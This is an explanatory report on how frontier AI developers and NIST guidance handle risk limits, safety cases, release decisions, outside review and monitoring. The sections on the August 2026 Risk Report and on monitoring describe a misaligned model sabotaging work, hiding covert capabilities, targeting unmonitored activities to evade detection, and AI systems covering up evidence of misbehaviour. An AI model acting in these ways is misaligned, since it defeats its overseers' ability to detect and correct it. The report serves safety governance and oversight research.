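For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence is too thin to support a number. Attacks are too rare to provide the necessary data, and no existing test covers the whole process, still distinguishes between the best models, and has support across companies. Anthropic's trials came closest to meeting these requirements. Experts' raw scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no published error ranges, so these differences may be due to chance.

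For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues set a limit on the pace of AI progress instead of estimating harm. The limit is five times the earlier trend for at least three months. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, about 2.7 times the earlier rate.

### The baseline problem

A limit on marginal risk depends on what the developer compares its model with. NIST's second draft, which covers only marginal risk, includes existing AI models in the baseline, so the baseline rises as developers release more models.

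In this invented example, the yearly chance of an attack is 1.0% before any models are available. The rule allows each new model to add up to 0.2 percentage points to the risk from those already released.

| Models released | Yearly chance of an attack | Added by the latest model | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15% | 0.15 points | 0.15 points |
| 2 | 1.30% | 0.15 points | 0.30 points |
| 5 | 1.75% | 0.15 points | 0.75 points |
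| 10 | 2.50% | 0.15 points | 1.50 points |

Every model passes, even though the chance of an attack has risen to two and a half times its original level. With a fixed baseline of 1.0%, the second model would have failed. Ziosi and colleagues warn that moving baselines could hide such a rise across the industry. They also note that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

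The problem gets worse if developers count models they expect competitors to release. Koessler and colleagues point out that each company could then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

There is still a good case for marginal comparison. Holding back one of many similar models protects almost nobody and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. Under a fixed baseline, a careful newcomer could also fail because of risks its competitors created.

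Ziosi and colleagues mention a precedent in European transport, where a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That rule works well when a new train replaces an old one, because the total risk doesn't rise. But a new AI model is often used alongside older ones instead of replacing them, and the older ones may never have been acceptably safe.

A regulator could combine the two comparisons by limiting both the risk each model adds and the total rise in risk since a fixed date. With a cap of 0.5 points on the total rise, the first three models in the example could go ahead, but the fourth could not until better defences or the withdrawal of an older model had lowered the risk. A single company couldn't run such a system, because it doesn't control what the others release. The regulator would also have to treat downloadable models more strictly, because their developers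 can't withdraw them.

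## Making the release decision and revising it afterwards

Once a developer has set a limit on risk, it can compare a finished model's estimated risk with that limit. In the extortion example, suppose the company accepts at most $50 million a year in added harm. Its new model solves 60% of the test tasks, the score at which the company has promised stronger safeguards than its current filters and account bans. But the estimated added harm with the current safeguards is $32 million a year, which is under the limit. The capability rule requires stronger safeguards and the risk limit does not, so the company needs a way to choose between them.

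### The margin of safety

The $32 million figure depends on the tests, the estimate and the safeguards all being about right. As with a capability threshold, the company needs a margin of safety between the estimate and the limit.

Suppose testers think that within six months attackers could find methods that raise the model's success rate from 60% to 80%. At 80%, the model would add $400 million in harm a year without safeguards and $100 million with the current ones, twice the $50 million limit. Safeguards would have to remove 87.5% of the harm to meet the limit, and the current ones remove 75%. This shortfall justifies the capability rule's requirement for stronger safeguards. If those remove 90% of the harm, $40 million a year remains at the higher success rate and about $13 million at the measured one.

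Structural engineers can choose a safety margin from records of how much steel beams vary and how often they fail. AI developers have few such records, and a company that assumed the worst about every input would never release anything. Developers can still state which errors their margin covers. Here the margin covers better attack methods but not a mistake in the estimate itself. If the true harm were twice the estimate, $80 million of harm would remain and the release would exceed the limit. The margin also has to be large enough to last until the next review.

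### Five possible decisions

A developer has more choices than yes or no, and it can combine them:

- **Release** the model with the safeguards it already has.
- **Limit access**, for example to vetted customers. Fewer people can then misuse the model, but most legitimate users lose its benefits too.
- **Add safeguards**, such as stricter filters. This works only if the company can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.
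- **Delay** the release. Testers get more time, and software companies can repair flaws before attackers use the model to find them. A delay with no stated purpose only postpones the same decision.
- **Stop** developing the model, or stop using it inside the company.

Stopping matters because a model can do harm before its release. Withholding a model from customers does not prevent theft of its weights or sabotage by the model while staff use it. Companies therefore also have to decide when to start using a model internally.

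### Why GovAI recommends both rules and judgement

Schuett and colleagues at GovAI included a combination of rules and risk judgements among their eight practices. The two protect against different mistakes.

A release rule mainly protects a company from its own wish to launch. When a model is ready and a competitor may be about to release something similar, the company can easily find a reason to dismiss a worrying result. A rule also lets outsiders check whether the company followed it, without having to repeat the whole risk analysis.

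Judgement lets a company handle cases it didn't foresee when it wrote its rules. A model may have a dangerous ability that no threshold covers, or score 59% when a rule applies at 60%, even though the test can't reliably distinguish the two scores. A company can also satisfy every rule and still accept too much risk overall.

The company also has to decide what happens when its rules and its judgement conflict. Under one cautious arrangement, it can use judgement to add restrictions but never to remove those that a rule requires. The drawback is that a badly worded threshold can then delay the release of a harmless model.

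Mowshowitz doubts that companies work this way. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even when it is technically below. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants much better evidence when they do so in response to a pending decision. This distinction is sensible because a company is most likely to misjudge a rule when the rule is delaying its product.

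### What a safety case contains

A **safety case** is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Nuclear power and aviation used safety cases long before AI companies did. A safety case usually has these parts:

- a main claim, precise enough to be false
- the setting in which the claim applies
- supporting claims, and an argument that they add up to the main one
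- evidence for each supporting claim
- the known ways in which the case could fail.

For the extortion example, the main claim might be that providing online access to the model for the next six months, with the stronger safeguards in place, will add less than $50 million a year in harm.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers will get the model to solve at most 80% of the tasks | A measured score of 60%, and the gains testers got from better methods on earlier models | A new method that adds more than 20 points |
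| That ability would add at most $400 million a year without safeguards | A risk estimate with inputs from outside experts | Many more criminal groups than the experts expected |
| The safeguards remove at least 90% of the added harm | Attempts by outside testers to get past them | A reliable way round the filters that spreads online |
| Nobody steals the weights | A security audit | A break-in, or a dishonest employee |

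If all four claims hold, at most $40 million remains, which is below the limit. A reader who thinks the safeguards remove only 80% can work out that $80 million would remain and the case would fail. This makes disagreement more productive than if the company had only said the risk is low. But the structure doesn't improve the evidence, and a company can choose supporting claims that are easy to defend. The case also covers only its stated setting, so the company would need a new case before it published the weights.

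For misaligned models, the simplest safety argument is that the model isn't capable enough to do serious damage. Anthropic expects early safety cases to depend heavily on this argument. As models improve, a developer will also have to show that code review and monitoring would stop sabotage, or that the model has no tendency to deceive people.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how a team wrote a misalignment safety case for models already in use. The team had spent more than two years on the subject and had written a couple of detailed cases for hypothetical future models, but found that working with real models revealed important practical constraints. For each of nine ways a model could cause harm, the team wrote a couple of pages explaining how the evidence together showed that the risk was low.

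### Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026

Anthropic's Risk Reports contain arguments of this kind for the whole company. The system card published with each new model mostly covers that model's abilities and behaviour. A Risk Report also covers safeguards, the overall level of risk, and models used only internally. Risk Reports follow their own schedule, so most releases happen between them. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

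The first report, in February 2026, rated four kinds of risk.

| Risk | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Very low but not negligible | No sign of dangerous long-term goals, and monitoring inside the company |
| Automated research | Very low | Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the necessary work fully |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Filters, vetting of exempt users, and security for the weights |
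| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The model could not yet help teams that already had ample resources |

In its argument about sabotage, Anthropic reasoned from experience with earlier models and from how it trains them that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals. It found no such goals when it tested the model's behaviour. It also argued that the model couldn't undermine those tests, and that it had little ability to reason in ways people can't read or to carry out long tasks reliably. It then examined eight specific routes to harm and argued that the risk from each was low.

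For each kind of risk, Anthropic assessed both how much its models add to the risk from other developers and how large the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment prevents a company from reporting a low figure merely because its competitors are just as dangerous.

Anthropic had announced that the reports would "quantify risk", but the ratings are in words. It does use a number for severity, saying that the forms of sabotage it prioritizes could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, which would turn a 2% chance into at least 3%. But it doesn't say how likely such sabotage is, so readers can't work out the expected harm.

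The report concluded that Anthropic's work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test", on the grounds that low risks were worth accepting to keep the company able to do beneficial things. A release decision ultimately requires this judgement, but it is also the one on which the company is least independent, because it is assessing the value of its own existence.

### The report of August 2026

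Anthropic published the second report on 14 August. It covered the company's models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its misalignment risk rating from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The argument about misalignment was more formal than in February. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out its structure. Anthropic divided the risk into kinds of misalignment and calculated each in the same way:

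*risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss*

It then rated most of the terms in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and harm | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The chance is high, because the company has seen examples, but the harm is low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | The chance is very low | Somewhat low |
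| Unknown, severe and present only in particular situations | The expected harm is low, though Anthropic is less confident of this | Low |

Most of these ratings also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate and control them. If models can hide misbehaviour, the fact that nobody has seen serious misbehaviour is only weak evidence that there is little of it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

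The case for the safeguards has a similar weakness. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, that the company would be monitoring many of those attempts, and that it would catch at least one and respond. Suppose monitoring catches 20% of attempts and a model makes ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. But a model that knew which activities went unmonitored could limit all ten attempts to those activities, and the chance of catching any would be close to zero. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

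Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low, but chose low because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz disagrees about the arguments and leans towards medium. He also points out that the company rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so the total risk could hardly be very low. The dispute is hard to settle because the report does not strictly define these ratings.

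The August report also revealed a failure that the first report had missed. Anthropic's biological weapons filters had been off for some of its own traffic from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic raised its February risk rating for these weapons from very low to low. The original rating had relied on the filters as a main safeguard. Testing how well the filters block dangerous answers would not have revealed this gap, because they weren't running on that traffic. A safety case therefore needs evidence that safeguards are running everywhere it relies on them.

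### Where METR disagreed

Anthropic has given METR confidential material so that it can check parts of these arguments. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, it published a more critical assessment of the February Risk Report's section on automated research.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with the survey:

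- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a 40% chance, which nobody would call very low.
- Five people at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, which could have pushed them towards answers that implied less risk.
- One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.
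- The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule the threshold out.

METR also objected to the reasoning. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't fully automate research, but METR countered that AI could speed up research dramatically before then. For instance, models might run and analyse all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a whole field. It recommended adding a survey answer for chances below 1%, surveying more people, and tracking measures such as how fast training methods become more efficient.

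The finding about months of public use also shows the review's limits as a check on releases. Opus 4.6 was already available when METR began its work on 6 March, and the review appeared on 8 May, so evidence from public use couldn't inform the decision to release the model. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it didn't do so and requested no redactions. METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

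When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, the reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The company asks for comments within 30 days and hopes eventually to receive the comments before the board and the trust complete their own review.

METR reviewed the August report's misalignment section on 20 October and its automated-research section on 5 November. By then the models in the report were more than three months old, and METR suspected that Anthropic had reached its automated-research threshold since the report. METR also tests some models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. These tests can be done in time to affect a release decision, but they cover less than a full review of a company's safeguards and reasoning.

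METR has also tried making its own assessment instead of commenting on a company's. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI operating outside their developers' control. This approach lets an outsider choose the questions and apply the same method to several companies, though the outsider still needs their cooperation.

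### Review inside the companies

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and other staff look for weak arguments and missing evidence. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive approve the reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves individual decisions about developing or releasing models, and Anthropic explains these decisions later in the reports.

Before using Model 2 widely inside the company, Anthropic held a separate review and tried the model in better-controlled settings. Mowshowitz welcomes this but notes that the review was short, consisted mostly of discussions among key staff, and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. He suggests that the main review should perhaps come at this stage, since internal use may be the greater danger. The argument is strongest for a model like Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release, because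 a review held only before a public launch would never take place.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a particular model, testing it further or strengthening its protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Its review is tied more closely to each release than Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports are. But the group is made up of OpenAI leaders who advise executives with authority over them, and the public sees less of their reasoning than it would in a Risk Report.

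OpenAI's use of safety cases is newer. Its September 2026 proposal to require safety documentation during training would move the decision to well before release, which makes sense if a model can do damage while still in training. The evidence is necessarily weaker at that stage because the developer has to forecast what the finished model will be able to do. A developer could update the case at set points during training and stop if the model's abilities exceed the forecast.

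### Two releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. The company said the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic's safety policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company limited access on its own judgement, not because the policy required it.

Limited access gives defenders a head start only if they can find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This supports keeping the model away from attackers, who need working exploits. How much the selected organisations gained is less clear, because defenders have to know about a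 flaw before they can repair it, although a working exploit can help show which repairs are most urgent.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examined the danger from the model's own behaviour. Three days after publishing it, the company clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. The original wording could have given readers too much confidence in that system.

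On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards included a filter that passed some requests to a weaker model. Users whose harmless questions trigger the filter still get an answer, so the company can make it stricter than it could if the filter simply refused. The protection then depends on how well the filter detects dangerous requests, including a large task that an attacker has split into innocent-looking parts.

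OpenAI's decision about Astra started from its framework, which requires safeguards for Critical models even during development. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused some work in August, then released Astra two days after concluding that the model was Critical. It later held back another version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI had been strengthening its protections since early August, so the short gap before Astra's release doesn't necessarily mean the release was rushed. Meeting the threshold for a Critical rating determined only that OpenAI needed safeguards, and its leaders still had to judge whether those safeguards reduced the risk enough.

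### Why releasing the weights is different

A developer that offers a model online can tighten its filters, ban an account or withdraw the model. It loses all these options when it publishes the weights. People can keep their copies, run them without filters, and train them to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch to it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company has badly misjudged a model, in which case the model causes $600 million of harm a year. If the company notices after two months and withdraws the online model, the harm is $100 million and the expected harm is $10 million. If people use downloaded copies for five years, the harm is $3 billion and the expected harm is $300 million, 30 times as much. The real difference would probably be smaller, because defences improve and attackers move on to newer models.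 Still, most of the difference comes from the company's inability to withdraw downloaded copies once it discovers its mistake.

The loss of safeguards adds to this. In illustrative figures from Anterola and colleagues, a model with downloadable weights adds about three and a half times as much yearly harm as the same model offered online with filters.

A developer that plans to publish weights should test what the model can do after skilled people have removed its refusals and trained it on dangerous tasks. Its risk estimate shouldn't count filters or account bans as protection. Removing hazardous material from the training data is more durable than refusals because the model never learns it, but an attacker may be able to supply the missing material later. The safety margin also has to cover years of improvement in attack methods, not just the months until the next review.

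Outside advice is especially useful before an open-weight release. In 2025, METR made recommendations on the experiments OpenAI used to assess the risks of its open-weight model, gpt-oss.

Publishing weights also has benefits. Researchers can examine the model closely, hospitals and firms can use it without sending private data to another company, and nobody can cut off their access. A developer can keep many of these benefits and reduce the danger by first offering the model online, watching how people misuse it, and publishing the weights only if the results support the original risk estimate.

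### Monitoring after release

Monitoring shows how people use a model, including ways that testers didn't consider. In 2024 Anthropic described plans for several layers of protection against weapons misuse. Filters would check requests and answers in real time. Slower systems would examine conversations afterwards, with a small model picking out suspicious ones for a stronger model to study. When someone found a new way past the safeguards, staff would block it and retrain the filters.

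Monitoring involves a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic monitors its models' work inside the company. One set of AI monitors flags possible misbehaviour, and a second stage cuts the false alarms by a factor of about 185. Researchers then read around 50 of the remaining records a week. But for two kinds of misbehaviour, the second stage also discarded most of the real cases. A model that misbehaves repeatedly will probably still get caught if the second stage discards real cases at random, but repetition won't make detection more likely if that stage consistently misses one type.

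Developers can look for such weaknesses by inviting people to attack the monitors. A METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI with similar results. Investigators can learn little from logs that a model could have edited, and METR argues that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

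### Reporting channels and incidents

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its safety policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. A complaint about the officer must go to a board member. The company promises to investigate each report, protect the person who made it from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. In March 2026 it published a revised procedure that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which is useful because people often notice a problem before they are sure it breaks a rule.

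Reports from outside the company are just as important. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on how to better anticipate such incidents. Anthropic has since set new conditions for outside groups that test its models' hacking abilities. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* requires them by default to run these tests in an isolated environment without internet access and to check the setup before each one.

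Near-misses provide evidence sooner than incidents do, because there are more of them. Suppose there is one incident for every 50 near-misses. A rise from 10 near-misses a month to 30 then raises the expected monthly number of incidents from 0.2 to 0.6. The company would see the change in near-misses almost at once, but might wait months for an incident. It would still have to check whether the danger grew, since better monitoring or a friendlier reporting system can also increase the count. Comparing near-misses per thousand monitored tasks removes part of this problem.

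### Using the evidence to change the decision

Misuse cases can show which parts of a threat model were wrong. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and uses speed, scale and depth to assess how much AI helped each attacker. It argues that the danger goes well beyond writing exploits, because AI lets attackers work faster, reach more targets and use fewer resources at many stages of an attack. A developer could use such evidence to revise the number of attempts per group in its risk estimate. But a developer learns only about the misuse it detects, so a lack of cases may mean that attackers are evading detection or using a competitor's model.

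Anthropic's policy requires it either to maintain the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or to track and report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. The next report could be up to six months away, so a company should decide before release which findings would be serious enough to make it reconsider the release immediately.

In the extortion example, suppose monitoring shows that the safeguards remove 85% of the added harm instead of the expected 90%. At the model's measured ability, the remaining harm rises from about $13 million to $19 million a year, still below the $50 million limit. At the higher ability that attackers might reach, it rises from $40 million to $60 million, which exceeds the limit. The company would have to repair the filters or restrict access before attackers improved, and correct the 90% figure before using it in the safety case for its next model.

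## How the practices fit with NIST's guidance

Most of the practices described so far also appear in some form in NIST's voluntary guidance. The main documents are a general framework for managing AI risk, a supplement on generative AI, and a draft on misuse of dual-use foundation models (NIST AI 800-1). Together they give a lot of advice on testing, safeguards and monitoring, but they leave each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

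### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. NIST (2026) says the framework is intended to better manage the risks of AI to individuals, organisations and society. It is voluntary, and any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI can apply it.

The framework divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks, what the organisation's rules are and how much risk it will tolerate. This function supports the other three.
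- **Map:** work out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks, with numbers where possible.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, reduce them, and respond when something goes wrong.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a system that looks for tumours in scans. Under Govern, the hospital names a person who can switch the system off. Under Map, it lists the kinds of scan and patient the system will handle. Under Measure, it checks how many tumours the system misses in each group of patients. Under Manage, it decides whether to use the system and what doctors should do when the system fails.

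NIST breaks the functions into 72 more specific outcomes. One is that the organisation has determined and documented its risk tolerance, and another is that it has decided whether development or deployment should go ahead. NIST does not say what the tolerance should be, because that depends on the system's use, the law and the organisation's priorities.

This works reasonably well for the hospital, which can compare the system's error rate with that of its own radiologists. The developer of a general-purpose model has no single use to map and no equivalent error rate. The framework says that development and deployment should stop safely when risks are unacceptable, for instance when catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage them. But it gives no test for deciding when risks are unacceptable. A developer could satisfy the framework by writing down a tolerance, testing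 its model and recording a decision to release it, without naming any ability that would have made it stop.

### The Generative AI Profile

In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1). A profile applies the framework's four functions to a particular technology or industry. This one covers systems that produce text, images and other content, and lists twelve risks that these systems create or make worse. The risks include cyberattacks, false statements presented as fact, privacy violations, environmental damage, copyright infringement, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

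The Profile suggests more than 200 actions, each tied to an outcome in the main framework. Some are similar to the practices of frontier developers. For example, NIST suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds for approving a release and prepare a plan for halting a system whose risk is unacceptable. But each organisation chooses its own thresholds, and most of the actions are meant for a much wider group than the few companies that train the most capable models, including, for example, a bank that adds a chatbot to its website.

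### How NIST AI 800-1 is organised

AI 800-1 is the narrowest of the three documents and the most useful to a frontier developer. The second draft, from January 2025, has seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of deployments.
5. Mitigate the risk before deployments.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
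7. Disclose how the organisation manages the risk.

NIST's guidance lists 20 practices under its objectives. Each comes with recommendations for doing it well and a list of documentation that would show whether the developer did it.

For example, one practice under the fourth objective is to have a red team attack the model's safeguards. NIST recommends choosing people who are independent of the developer and have no reason to want the attack to fail, and giving them at least as much information as a real attacker would have. The developer then documents the team's expertise, its goal, how long it had, what access it had and how far it got. Readers can use these details to decide how much weight to give the result, and give it less if, for instance, the team was three generalists who spent two days on the task.

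A developer can replace any practice with another, document the alternative and explain why it works at least as well. This leaves room for better methods, which is sensible because NIST calls the current ones "nascent". However, no one else has to approve the explanation, so the developer decides by its own standards whether the alternative is good enough.

### Following one ability through the seven objectives

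To see how the objectives connect, suppose a developer's current model can find common flaws in websites, and the company is about to train a more capable one.

To **identify** the risk, the developer studies models already in use and forecasts what the new one might add. A forecast that the model will "find flaws" is too vague, because a common website flaw and a flaw in a well-protected operating system differ greatly in difficulty and impact. NIST's cyber appendix gives three ways a model could increase attacks. Automation lets a group attack more targets with the same staff. Attainment lets a group succeed more often, for instance by using previously unknown flaws that it could not have afforded to buy. Accessibility lets people who previously lacked the skill carry out attacks.

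The developer writes separate threat profiles for a criminal gang and a hostile state, then estimates the likelihood and impact of each. The appendix also suggests considering targets that are unprofitable for skilled criminals today. If breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 of an expert's time and yields $2,000 on average, few criminals will bother. A model that cut the cost to $500 would make thousands of such firms worth attacking, even if it found no flaw that an expert would have missed.

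The **plan** matches each expected ability with safeguards. Filters and account bans might be enough if the model finds only common flaws. If it can find unknown flaws in operating systems, the company might warn software makers first and then give access only to vetted customers. NIST also recommends planning what to do if the safeguards prove inadequate.

At this stage, NIST lists an increase in a model's expected benefits among the reasons for a developer to revise its risk tolerance and safeguards. Accepting more risk for a larger benefit can be reasonable, but this recommendation is questionable because a company usually becomes more confident of the benefits as a launch approaches, which is when a limit set earlier is most useful.

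To **protect** the model, the developer asks who would want to steal it, such as a hostile state with help from an employee. NIST suggests limiting the number of staff with access to the weights and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. It also says that if managing the risk depends on keeping the model secret, the organisation should develop it only when the risk of theft is low enough, a threshold NIST does not define, and should adjust or halt the work when that risk rises.

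To measure the ability, testers can begin with short pieces of code that contain security flaws. If the model can't find these flaws, it is unlikely to find any in a whole browser. If it can, testers move on to simulated networks and then to real software on machines they are authorised to attack. In its appendix on measurement, NIST treats this last kind of test as a close match for the misuse.

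The red team then tries to get the protected model to do the same work. NIST recommends that any substitute task be at least as easy as the real one. If the team fails at an easier task, an attacker with similar resources will probably fail at the real one. But attackers may have more time, such as six months when the red team has two weeks. NIST suggests making up for the shorter time by giving the team more access or dividing the task into smaller parts.

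The developer next has to **mitigate** the risk, which in this draft includes the decision about deployment. It estimates the residual risk and leaves a margin of safety, which should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain. NIST's examples include working with cybersecurity professionals to repair flaws before offering a model widely, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If the developer still can't manage the risk, it should consider changing or delaying the deployment.

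After release, the developer must **monitor** use, and NIST recommends combining automated scanning with human checks. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million conversations are attempts to attack someone's software, and an automated scan flags 90 of them, along with 1% of the harmless conversations. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,089 flagged conversations would be real attacks. Banning every flagged user would mostly punish legitimate programmers, so a person or a more accurate system has to check the results. NIST also suggests drills for urgent cases, such as when a method of getting past the filters spreads overnight.

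Finally, the developer should **disclose** its methods, test results and safeguards in regular public reports, in as much detail as is safe. It should also share verified reports of misuse with incident databases and other developers. If a test of this ability found an unrepaired flaw in a popular browser, publishing the full result would give attackers a flaw to exploit, so the developer would have to tell the browser's maker first and publish the details later.

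### Where each practice belongs

The table places the practices under the AI RMF's functions and the objectives of AI 800-1. Several could go under more than one function.

| Practice | AI RMF function | AI 800-1 objective | Fit with AI 800-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Govern | 2 and 7 | Loose: a plan and public reports, but no public promise to stop |
| Risk taxonomy | Map | 1 | Partial: a list of threat profiles, for misuse only |
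| Threat models | Map | 1 | Close for misuse, none for misaligned models |
| Capability tests and red-teaming | Measure | 4 | Close |
| Capability thresholds | Govern and Manage | 2 | Loose: abilities matched with safeguards, but no set levels |
| Risk estimates | Map and Measure | 1 and 5 | Close |
| Risk tolerance | Govern and Map | 2 and 5 | Partial: each developer sets its own |
| Safeguards and weight security | Manage | 3 and 5 | Close |
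| Margin of safety | Manage | 5 | Close, with no suggested size |
| Safety case | No clear place; Manage is nearest | 2 and 5 | Loose: only some of the contents |
| Release decision | Manage | 5 | Close for public releases, weaker for use inside the company |
| Monitoring | Manage | 6 | Close |
| Incident reporting | Manage | 6 and 7 | Close for misuse |

Safety policies have no clear place in NIST's draft because their contents are spread across it. A developer that follows the second objective will have a plan for testing, safeguards and release decisions, and one that follows the seventh will publish details of how it makes those decisions. A developer that follows both could combine the plan and the published details and call the result a safety policy, but it can follow all 20 practices without making any if-then commitments.

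A safety case is missing for a similar reason. NIST recommends explaining why the planned safeguards are adequate and recording the basis for concluding that a release was within the organisation's risk tolerance, which would both be important parts of a safety case. But most of the other documentation shows that the developer carried out a particular practice. A company could document its red teaming, security audit and filters well without showing that together they keep the risk below its limit. The draft has no separate practice for making that argument.

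### What commenters wanted

NIST published the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

Schuett and colleagues at GovAI asked NIST to recommend safety policies and safety cases, and objected to relying on risk thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI systems escaping human control, wanted guidance on risks other than misuse. Others worried that the recommendations would be too demanding for small developers or low-risk models, or would treat publishing weights as irresponsible in itself.

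In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed reorganising the draft's seven objectives to follow a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the draft but called for a mechanism for reporting misuse after deployment. It also asked NIST to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, and to address systems in which misuse can spread from one AI agent to others.

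#### What NIST changed

The second draft responded most to the commenters who wanted proportionality. NIST presents its practices as adaptable examples and accepts that a developer's size and resources may affect how it applies them. The objective about protecting a model from theft applies only "if necessary". According to the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, a company may not need the strongest protection for its weights unless it has identified a threat from well-resourced attackers.

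That appendix also applies proportionality to a model's abilities, grouping them by how much legitimate use they have and suggesting different access for each group. Reviewing scientific literature has many legitimate uses, so basic identity checks and monitoring may be enough. Help with laboratory work is also valuable but more dangerous, and may justify checking that the user belongs to a recognised institution. Help with spreading a harmful agent has very few legitimate uses, so the developer might restrict it tightly. A company could apply this approach without refusing every question about biology, though many requests will fall between the groups.

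NIST also revised the draft to make it more useful to developers of open models. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and institutions that promotes open AI development, credits NIST with adopting many of its recommendations. NIST put more emphasis on marginal risk, so an open model that offers nothing beyond existing tools needs few extra precautions. NIST still suggests offering a model online before publishing its weights.

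Even a developer that intends to publish its model's weights has a reason to protect them until testing is finished. If someone steals and posts them before then, the developer can no longer decide against publication.

The new draft also gives advice to organizations other than the original developer. Cloud companies can help secure model weights, websites that host models can look for versions designed for misuse, and app stores can set rules for the products they distribute. This advice is particularly relevant to open models, whose developers can't monitor most users. NIST also added the appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse.

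The requests about structure had less effect. NIST kept the seven objectives and used a diagram to show where each belongs in a model's lifecycle. It recommends that developers define which events to report as incidents and use a common format, but it doesn't set up a body to receive the reports. NIST also didn't make safety policies or safety cases separate practices.
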